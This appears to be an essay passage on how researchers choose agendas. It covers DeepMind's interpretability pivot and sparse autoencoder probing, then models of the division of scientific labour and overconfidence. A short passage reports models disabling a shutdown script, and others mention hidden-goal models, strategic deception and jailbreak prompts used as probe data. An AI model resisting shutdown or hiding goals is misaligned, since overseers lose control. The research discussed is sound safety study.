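She should tell the model to defend evaluations using specific papers, and to concede a point only if she offers a new argument or new evidence. If it concedes, she can give her winning argument to a different model in a new conversation, without revealing which side she is on, and ask for the best reply. She should then send the exchange to Tom and ask him to mark anything an evaluations researcher wouldn't have said and any point he wouldn't have conceded.

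## How Google DeepMind's interpretability team reassessed its own specialty

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team publicly questioned the value of its own specialty. It announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The team had spent much of 2024 on a technique that turned out to be less useful than it had hoped. It published its results and its reasons, so outsiders can run some of the checks on them.

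### What the team was trying to build

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in a July 2025 interview that researchers can see every number a neural network computes but don't know what the numbers mean. The intermediate results are long lists of numbers called activations. Many researchers thought that networks use superposition, meaning that they pack several unrelated concepts into the same numbers.

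A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to untangle the activations. It has a large dictionary of patterns, called latents, and rebuilds each activation by adding a few of them together. One of the team's dictionaries had about 131,000 latents. Researchers hope each latent stands for a concept people can recognise. For example, an autoencoder might rebuild the activation for a question about Paris from one latent for questions, one for France and one for cities.

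The approximation error is the difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one. In 2024 the team designed autoencoders that reduced this error without using more latents, but it didn't know how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024. The experiments quickly showed whether the error had fallen, but gave almost no feedback on whether the work was worth doing.

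### A prediction that failed

The team then looked for a practical task on which autoencoders could compete with simpler methods. They chose recognising harmful requests that look different from those in the training data, because they expected autoencoders to have an edge there. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025.

Smith and colleagues compared two kinds of probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. A linear probe uses all the numbers in an activation, while a sparse probe uses only a few of the autoencoder's latents. The researchers expected the sparse probe to ignore accidental patterns in the training data and therefore do better on new kinds of data.

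They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, using activations from Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying. Other prompts made an innocent request about harmful-looking text, such as counting its words. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent requests that were not in the training data.

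The linear probe was almost perfect even on this test, scoring a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one about 99.9 per cent of the time. Sparse probes with a single latent couldn't even fit the training data. With about 20 latents, they did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones, the opposite of the prediction. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

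Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the reconstructed activations to check whether the autoencoders had lost important information. The table shows how much the probes' scores fell, where a perfect score is 1.

| Prompts | Original autoencoder | After more training on chats |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |
| New prompts of the same kinds | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
| New kinds of prompt | 0.048 | 0.039 |

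Rebuilding the activations hurt performance very little on familiar kinds of prompt, but 16 to 27 times as much on new kinds. Someone who tested only familiar kinds would have missed the problem.

The autoencoders did help reveal a flaw in the data. One latent was good at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. Smith and colleagues corrected this flaw before comparing the probes, and the correction probably helped the linear probe too. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could also reveal such flaws.

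### How much should the failure count?

Smith and colleagues didn't think their result alone justified a change of direction. They also cited three negative results from other projects, on probing models, making them forget things and steering their behaviour. Given all this evidence, the team gave basic research on autoencoders lower priority but kept using them as a tool, mainly to explore behaviour that nobody could explain.

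Suppose the team had begun with a 50 per cent chance that autoencoders were a big step forward, and each failure was 1.5 times as likely if they weren't. Four independent failures would lower the chance to about 16 per cent. But the projects weren't fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both the DeepMind report and Kantamneni and colleagues' paper. If those two projects count as one, the chance falls only to 23 per cent, and the team's decision is reasonable either way.

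After seeing the result, Smith and colleagues became less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should have performed better. Perhaps harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts, or perhaps better training would produce cleaner latents. One reader argued that a linear probe is bound to be good at finding a concept people have already defined, and that a fairer test would be whether autoencoders help predict what the model will do. Kahneman's experience is a reason to be wary of explanations that appear only after a prediction fails. Some of these explanations may be correct, but the team changed its priorities anyway.

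The team also had reasons to want the opposite result, since it had built and released a large set of autoencoders called Gemma Scope. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the researchers behind *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, describes how promising results repeatedly misled them until they found a strong simple method to compare against, and admits that they "really wanted SAEs to win". A conclusion is better evidence of sound reasoning when the researchers didn't want to reach it. Reporting an unwanted conclusion may have hurt the DeepMind team less than it seems, though, because LessWrong promoted the team's report partly for its candour about changing course.

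### The new programme

In December the team said it would choose problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well and suit its comparative advantage. It would measure progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for a longer-term goal. For example, one group of researchers can train a model to have a hidden goal, and another can try to discover that goal.

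The team says researchers can still follow their curiosity, but recommends that they stop after a fixed period, ideally two weeks, to look for a task that shows whether they have found anything real. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including reading the model's written reasoning.

The team called complete reverse-engineering one bet among several, but argued that one more interpretability researcher would probably do more good on proxy tasks. That argument is about how to do interpretability, not whether it matters more than evaluations or control. According to Wiblin's summary of the July interview, Nanda thinks mechanistic interpretability is probably too popular compared with other alignment research.

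### Whose advantages are they?

The team lists five comparative advantages that it expects many interpretability researchers to share. The last column is a judgement about how far other researchers share them.

| Advantage | What it means | How specific is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Working with internals | Reading or changing activations, for instance to build cheap monitors | Most specific, though linear probes are easy to learn |
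| Deep dives | Finding out why a model did something | Shared with many evaluations researchers |
| Scientific mindset | Testing rival explanations when nobody knows the answer | Widely shared |
| Qualitative insight | Finding the main factors behind one piece of behaviour | Partly specific, but reading the model's reasoning often works |
| Unsupervised discovery | Finding patterns nobody thought to look for | Fairly specific, and the main remaining use of autoencoders |

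The team concedes that a scientific mindset is "hardly unique to interpretability". It thinks this mindset is more common in interpretability than among people who build leading language models, but sees a smaller difference between interpretability and academic machine learning. It also admits that it's hard to judge whether the field has too much or too little of this skill.

One of the team's projects shows that a deep dive can take little specialist skill. Some models had disabled a script that was supposed to shut them down. The team read one model's reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. After they clarified the instruction, the model always allowed the shutdown. Nanda told Wiblin that outsiders could easily do this kind of research. If simple methods usually work, researchers should use them, but then interpretability researchers have less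 of an advantage over everyone else.

Most of the list is about fit, because the team compares interpretability researchers with other people and says little about what else those researchers could be doing. The team also says that access to DeepMind's models, training data and computing power affects which projects it chooses. A researcher who left DeepMind would lose that access.

### Does the programme suit the team too well?

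In a companion piece, Google DeepMind lists research areas for the new programme, including explaining suspicious behaviour and building monitors from activations. It says interpretability is good at qualitative insight but weak at complete or precise explanations, so the team is choosing goals that don't require high confidence. The team may be making sensible use of its comparative advantage, or it may be choosing only the questions its tools can answer. Either motive would produce a programme that fits the team's skills, so the fit alone is very weak evidence of rationalization.

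The team's concessions are more informative, because a team looking for excuses to keep its methods would probably have made fewer of them. It gave autoencoders lower priority after a year of work on them. It says interpretability has a limited advantage in AI control, apart from a few tasks such as monitoring. It also warns that changing a model's internals during training has to work better than simply using better data, which is often difficult.

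However, the team now defines its field much more broadly. The field used to cover understanding models through their internals, but now includes any work on understanding models and any work on their internals. This excludes little except ordinary machine learning, so the team can nearly always find an important problem that suits it.

Nanda says the team first lists ways to help AGI go well, then keeps those that matter most, and only then asks which ones suit interpretability researchers. That is the right order, but the team admits that it doesn't reason from first principles for every project and only rethinks its strategy now and then. It could check itself by publishing a few important problems it rejected because others were better placed to solve them. On the skill-swap test, the team hardly needs to say what a statistician should do, because its advice is mainly for people who already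 have interpretability skills.

The team also asks whether it changed course to prove its usefulness to Google. It answers that it has a lot of freedom and sincerely believes in the new approach, which is weak evidence. Its better point is that people outside AGI companies, including Buck Shlegeris, had already argued for something similar, although Shlegeris has a stake in a rival agenda.

### Which reasons came first?

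The team says its case depends on two premises. Its main priority is to make AGI go well, and it wants its work to produce benefits within about ten years. Yet it also says it would take roughly the same approach with other long-term goals, and that quick feedback would still matter if AGI were 20 years away. So it isn't clear that the general method depends on either premise, though both affect which problems the team chooses.

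The team also expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble today's language models. This premise may matter more, though it appears only in the team's answers to objections. If it is wrong, results from proxy tasks may not carry over, and the team accepts that more fundamental science would then look more reasonable.

Smith and colleagues say they made the prediction about sparse probes before they had the evidence, but they published it together with the results. The ten-year premise and the list of advantages appeared in December, nine months after the team reported giving autoencoders lower priority. Nanda had said in July that complete understanding probably wouldn't arrive in time, but that was also after the tests. These later premises may be lessons from experience, but the autoencoder results can't count as a successful test of them.

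The team's main reason for its new approach has also changed. It says it switched because models had become more interesting to study and ambitious work had made disappointing progress, but that the strongest argument now is that the new approach seems to have more impact. Good results would be a legitimate new reason. But a conclusion that stays the same while its main support changes is still worth checking for rationalization, especially when nobody has measured the new approach's impact against the old one's.

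In March, Smith and colleagues said they might return to autoencoders if there was significant progress on the technique's main problems. They didn't say how much progress they would need to see, or by when. They could have promised, for instance, to put two people back on autoencoders if a new design beat linear probes on three of five agreed tasks by the end of 2026.

### The case for complete understanding

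Leo Gao of OpenAI defends reverse-engineering in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares it to using a debugger, which shows what a program is doing at each step, instead of adding print statements and guessing. He also argues that future AI will differ greatly from current models, and that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

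Gao thinks ambitious work already has good feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from their explanations and see whether the model still performs well. They can also remove everything outside a circuit, the small part of a network that they think produces a behaviour. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's group has explained behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But the group trained new models to be easy to interpret, and nobody knows how well its approach would work on existing ones.

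Every current method still scores zero on the strictest measures. Gao sees this as plenty of room for progress, but these measures may share a weakness with approximation error, since it isn't clear how high a score would have to be before it helped anyone make AI safer. The DeepMind team wants to judge ambitious work by its results on practical tasks. A commenter on Gao's post doubted that anyone could fully understand a system as detailed as a large model, but still wanted some researchers to pursue ambitious projects.

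### Discoveries without a plan

In a comment on the December statement, Richard Ngo argued that it's almost impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, and Ngo thinks that worrying about impact within ten years would have made such work less likely. David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) makes a similar argument with the example of Galileo, who had no practical reason to point his telescope at the sky but found moons around Jupiter.

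A reader objected that Galileo was trying to answer the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the essay. Stories about famous discoveries also leave out the curious people who found nothing, so they show that research without a practical plan can succeed, but not how often it does.

The team replies that the objection may be right, and that its members disagree about how much basic science to do. It wants some researchers to follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do because they enjoy it. Researchers can continue after two weeks if they have ideas or see signs of progress, as long as they make a deliberate decision to continue.

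The team also describes a project, led by Christina Lu, that doesn't fit its advice very well. Lu's group spent a month or two exploring what a model's "assistant" character is before finding something it could test. The team thinks the project might have failed if it had started with proxy tasks. It attributes the success partly to good research taste and access to new models, advantages it expects few readers to have. But it could be hard to tell who has good taste before they have found anything.

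### When proxy tasks drift from the goal

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly sympathetic review, warns that a proxy task score may become a worse measure of the real goal the harder people work to improve it. The team had already made the same point. A lie detector that catches only models that openly write "I should lie now" would do well on an easy test but miss strategic deception. The team recommends checking regularly for such failures and changing the task when it stops tracking the goal. That should help, but the person who decides whether the task still works may be the one whose method scores best on it.

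*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) makes a different objection, that whether a method beats simpler ones on a task is an unreliable guide to how much it teaches researchers about how a model works. If only the score decides which projects continue, interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals but have little chance to learn from them. The DeepMind team does accept tests of understanding as proxy tasks, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from behaving deceptively. That partly answers the objection, but work that takes years to produce a testable prediction would still be hard to justify by this standard.

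### What 2026 has added

New evidence supports the team's regret about approximation error. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three found only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well and still miss most of the features researchers are looking for. Real activations may differ from artificial data, but researchers can't run the same test on them because nobody knows their true features.

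Aiming for a low reconstruction error can sometimes be useful, however. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They rewarded the pair only for rebuilding it accurately. AI agents that could read the descriptions did better than other methods at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, which is the sort of practical test the DeepMind team recommends. But *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* points out that the descriptions can include things that aren't in the activation, and that researchers can't tell which part of the activation produced a description.

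The biggest challenge to the team's pessimism comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. In it, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, one of the obstacles the DeepMind team had cited. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an old image model had seemed interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the model's design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata says people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

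In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons in language models are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations from one type of model increased its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. The post warns that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether interpretability methods work on those companies' unpublished designs.

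If Goodfire's researchers are correct, the DeepMind team was right to give autoencoders lower priority, since there was less to untangle than people thought, but may have given up on complete reverse-engineering too soon. Goodfire also has a stake in this conclusion. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying or partnering with the company, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions partly by predicting when neurons would fire. A harder test would be whether the descriptions help people find a model's hidden goal faster than they could with simple probes or by reading its reasoning.

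## When correcting the bias costs more than it saves

If Goodfire's researchers are right about neurons, the field was lucky that some people kept trying to understand whole networks after DeepMind's team had stopped, even if not all of them had good reasons. Some philosophers of science argue that a field can benefit from researchers who overrate their own work, because they keep exploring ideas that everyone else would drop too early. If so, checks that make each researcher more accurate could leave the field worse off.

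### Ten researchers and two methods

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) gives the example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for their persistence, even if it was irrational.

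In Kitcher's model, scientists choose between two methods of solving the same problem. If n of them use a method, its chance of success in the simplest version is

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where p is its chance with unlimited researchers and k is how quickly extra people help. Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both work, so their chances can be added together.

Suppose there are ten researchers, p is 50 per cent for the first method and 30 per cent for the second, and k is 0.3 for both.

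| On the first method | On the second method | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 48% |
| 7 | 3 | 62% |
| 6 | 4 | 63% |
| 2 | 8 | 50% |

If everyone picks the method that the evidence favours, all ten people work on the first. The tenth person adds less than one percentage point, while the first person on the second method would add nearly eight. The best split is six people on the first method and four on the second.

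Kitcher then imagines scientists who care only about winning a prize, which everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting. If all ten use the first method, each has a 4.8 per cent chance of winning, while anyone who switched to the second would have a 7.8 per cent chance. Scientists keep switching until seven use the first method and three use the second, at which point nobody gains by moving. These selfish scientists therefore do much better as a group than truth-seekers who ignore what their colleagues are doing.

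Science's priority rule is a real incentive of this kind. It gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close anyone else was. Michael Strevens's *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) explains the rule as a way of spreading effort across research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible.

Credit probably works less well in alignment, because nobody can award a prize for making advanced AI safe until it is too late to guide anyone's choice of agenda. Researchers earn credit sooner for papers, and AE Studio suspects that this draws them towards agendas that are already popular.

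Selfishness can also fail to draw researchers to a new method when that method achieves little until enough people use it. In another version of Kitcher's model, a researcher who switches alone gains nothing, so a large community can get stuck on the first method. The head of a laboratory can solve this by moving the whole group at once. An alignment agenda that needs ten people and shared software may similarly depend on a founder who is more confident than the evidence justifies.

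### Stubbornness in simulations

The scientists in Kitcher's model know each method's chances of success, whereas the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated researchers who have to learn them. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes a version in which one treatment works 50 per cent of the time and another 50.1 per cent. In each round, every researcher runs 1,000 trials of the treatment they think is better, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from.

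A run of bad luck can convince the whole group that the better treatment is worse, so they stop using it and never discover their mistake. Zollman found that groups were more likely to reach the right answer if their members heard from fewer colleagues. Strong initial beliefs, which take a lot of evidence to shift, can also keep people testing the unpopular treatment for longer.

Gabriel and O'Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, added confirmation bias to a similar simulation. The simulated researchers always accepted their own results but sometimes ignored other people's, especially surprising ones. Groups with more bias settled on the better option more often but took longer. When the researchers instead rejected unlikely results outright, some groups split permanently, and some members never learned which option was better.

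In the mid-twentieth century, doctors abandoned the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, and it returned only decades later. The usual account of this well-known case is that one large study by a prominent gastroenterologist convinced too many people. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) re-examines that account, so ulcers may not be a clear case of a delay that a little more stubbornness could have prevented.

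Rosenstock and colleagues reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings and found that hearing from fewer researchers helped only when the group was small, each round produced little data, and the options were nearly equal. With ten researchers and 1,000 tries each per round, the benefit was less than two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent. In groups of 100 with Zollman's original treatments, researchers who heard from everyone reached the right answer 99.12 per cent of the time, in 20 rounds on average. Those who heard from only two neighbours always reached it, but took 1,977 rounds on average.

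This result is about communication, and Rosenstock and colleagues recommend stubborn or exploratory researchers as a better solution, because such researchers can still learn from everyone's data. But stubbornness, like isolation, helps by keeping both options under test, so it is unlikely to help much when a group would have found the answer anyway.

Alignment may be in the narrow range where these effects matter, since the field is small and its agendas are hard to compare. But the simulated researchers can count how often each option succeeds, and those counts eventually end their disagreements. Nobody can count how often an alignment agenda has made advanced AI safe, so a researcher who is stubborn about an agenda's importance may stay wrong.

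### What an arguing group needs

The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think confirmation bias may have evolved because it helps groups reason. As Gabriel and O'Connor describe the argument, disagreement forces each person to develop good arguments for their own position, which helps the group judge the options. The philosopher Uwe Peters similarly argues that values that push a scientist towards a predetermined conclusion can make science more reliable at the group level, even when they harm that scientist's own thinking.

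Groups can be better than individuals at some reasoning tasks. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9 per cent of students solved the Wason selection task alone, compared with 75 per cent of small groups. But most people recognise the answer to that puzzle once somebody explains it. The question of how important an agenda is has no such answer, so a group may side with the most confident speaker instead of the one with the best argument.

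One-sided reasoning works only if the group contains people who disagree, care more about getting the answer right than about winning, and judge other people's arguments more fairly than their own. An interpretability team discussing whether interpretability matters usually lacks that disagreement. Nadia and Tom do disagree, but they would still need listeners who could change their own minds without risking their jobs.

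### Keeping a field varied without false beliefs

A field can get the benefits of variety without anyone fooling themselves. In the example with two methods, a funder could pay six people to use the first and four to use the second, even if all ten agreed that the first was more promising. If the split depended on bias instead, nobody would control how many people used each method. If eight of the ten overrated the second method and used it, the chance of success would be 50 per cent, hardly better than if nobody had used it.

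Researchers can also spread out across agendas on their own. *Research Motivations and "The Division of Cognitive Labor"*, a reply to Kitcher, points out that when the evidence favours one theory by only 51 to 49, a rational scientist would suspend judgement and be willing to explore either. Even with stronger evidence, someone who cares only about the truth might choose the neglected theory because there is more left to discover. An alignment researcher who asks how much one more person would add to each agenda is reasoning the same way.

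Kitcher considers this kind of rationality altruistic, and doubts that real scientists are altruistic enough for science to rely on it. But science needn't rely on selfishness either. Viola (2015) argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that the division of work doesn't depend only on an invisible hand, because institutions inside and outside science also affect it. In the simulations in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009), a mixture of mavericks and followers was ideal for many kinds of research. A maverick needs to like unexplored ideas, but doesn't have to believe they are the best.

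Researchers who overrate their agenda also draw other people into it. The simulated researchers only share data, but real enthusiasts give talks, train students and apply for grants. Bias would spread people out if each of them overrated a different agenda, but researchers who trained together are likely to overrate the same one. An enthusiast for agent foundations, which has about eight people, might recruit a badly needed ninth, while one for interpretability, which has more than a hundred, is more likely to recruit someone who would have been more useful elsewhere. Researchers on popular agendas therefore have the most reason to check themselves for bias.

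Deliberate allocation can also go wrong, because the funder may be mistaken. Much of the money in alignment comes from one organisation, so a few stubborn people who disagree with it are useful insurance against its mistakes. A second funder with different views would provide the same insurance without requiring anyone to be irrational.

### Failing a check when your case is sound

Even if the field would benefit from less bias, a researcher can overdo the checks. Suppose Nadia's case is sound and she runs six checks like the demanding one described earlier, which 70 per cent of sound cases pass. If the results are independent and she gives up after her first failure, she has an 88 per cent chance of abandoning a good agenda.

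She should combine all the evidence instead. Each pass multiplies the odds that her case is sound by 3.5, and each fail multiplies them by 0.375. If she starts at 50 per cent, passes four checks and fails two, she should be about 95 per cent confident that her case is sound. Real checks overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but an anxious researcher may still underestimate it if she remembers only the two failures.

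Researchers like this may be fairly common, because how people misjudge themselves depends on how hard the task is. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Don Moore and Paul Healy (2008) gave people easy and difficult quizzes and asked them to estimate their own scores and other people's. On difficult quizzes, people overestimated their own scores but thought they had done worse than others. They made the opposite errors on easy quizzes, underestimating their scores but thinking they had done better than others.

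Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know little about their own performance and even less about anyone else's. After a difficult quiz, they know they did badly but don't fully account for everyone else having done badly too. They also tend to be too sure that their estimates are accurate, and this kind of overconfidence was more persistent than the other kinds.

Alignment research is difficult, so the same person could be overconfident that a project will succeed and still underestimate how they compare with their colleagues. Researchers who submitted papers to NeurIPS overestimated their chances of acceptance. But a researcher's claim to be a good fit for the work is a comparison with other people, and people doing difficult work tend to underrate themselves in such comparisons. Nobody seems to have measured this in alignment researchers. Those who tend to doubt themselves should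 probably spend less time looking for flattering memories and more time asking a supervisor how long the work takes other people, as Nadia did.

### Time and motivation

The checks take time away from research. Nadia expects to produce 10 units of value in three years, or about 0.064 a week. Six weeks of trial work and three weeks on the joint experiment could therefore reduce that output by up to 0.58 units, although both would produce some useful research. If the checks have a 10 per cent chance of leading her to make a switch worth 4 units, their expected benefit is 0.4 units and she should skip them. At 20 per cent, the expected benefit is 0.8 units and she should go ahead.

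She can save time by starting with checks that take an hour and running the longer ones only if her choice still seems close. She should also set a date for the next review and not reopen the question before then unless something important changes, because reconsidering her agenda every week would keep her from finding out what three months of uninterrupted work could achieve.

Doubt can also reduce the value of a researcher's work. If losing faith in interpretability made Nadia 30 per cent less productive, her three years of work would be worth 7 units, no more than if she moved to evaluations, even though neither agenda had changed. Some people conclude that researchers have to believe in their work to do it well, particularly when it may take years to show results. Kitcher lists perseverance and personal investment among the traits that can help a scientific community divide its work.

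Experiments give this view only partial support. Elizabeth Tenney, Jennifer Logg and Don Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, found that optimism made people persist longer but improved their performance less than others expected. People also recommended more optimism to someone carrying out a decision than to someone still making it. That advice seems sensible for alignment researchers, though these experiments used short tasks, and persistence may matter more in a project that lasts years.

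Nadia also may not need to believe that interpretability is the most important agenda in the field. She can work hard if she thinks that her project is worthwhile and that she has a reasonable chance of finishing it.

### Can people commit to an agenda without believing it is the best?

Kitcher distinguishes believing a theory from pursuing it. Similarly, Nadia can commit to interpretability for two years while thinking evaluations probably matter more. If her supervisors' estimates of her speed are right, she should stay in interpretability unless evaluations are more than 1.5 times as important. She can put all her effort into it without telling newcomers that it is the best choice for them.

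People find it hard to keep commitment and belief completely separate. *Self-Persuasion* (Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele, 2022) studied international debating competitions that randomly assign experienced debaters to one side of a question. The debaters became more confident in their side and changed their factual beliefs to suit it. The effect was smaller than in laboratory experiments, but it persisted after an hour of hearing the opposing arguments and when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger.

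Those debaters knew their side had been assigned at random, and they had no reason to defend it after the competition. Nadia chose interpretability herself and has defended it for four years, so her commitment has probably affected her beliefs more. But the debaters' beliefs moved only part of the way toward their assigned side, which suggests that people can keep their beliefs partly separate from their commitments.

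Nadia can test how well she keeps her commitment from influencing her belief. When she commits to the two years, she writes down how likely she thinks it is that interpretability matters more than evaluations, and gives the estimate to Tom. Every six months, she makes a new estimate without looking at the old ones and lists the evidence that has changed her mind. Suppose her estimate rises from 45 to 65 per cent. If Tom doesn't think the evidence on her list justifies much of that rise, her commitment has probably influenced her belief.

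She can also decide how she would divide a million dollars of someone else's money between the two agendas, with none of it going to her own team. If she would give most of it to evaluations and still go back to her interpretability project the next day, she is separating her judgment of the agendas from her commitment to her own work fairly well.
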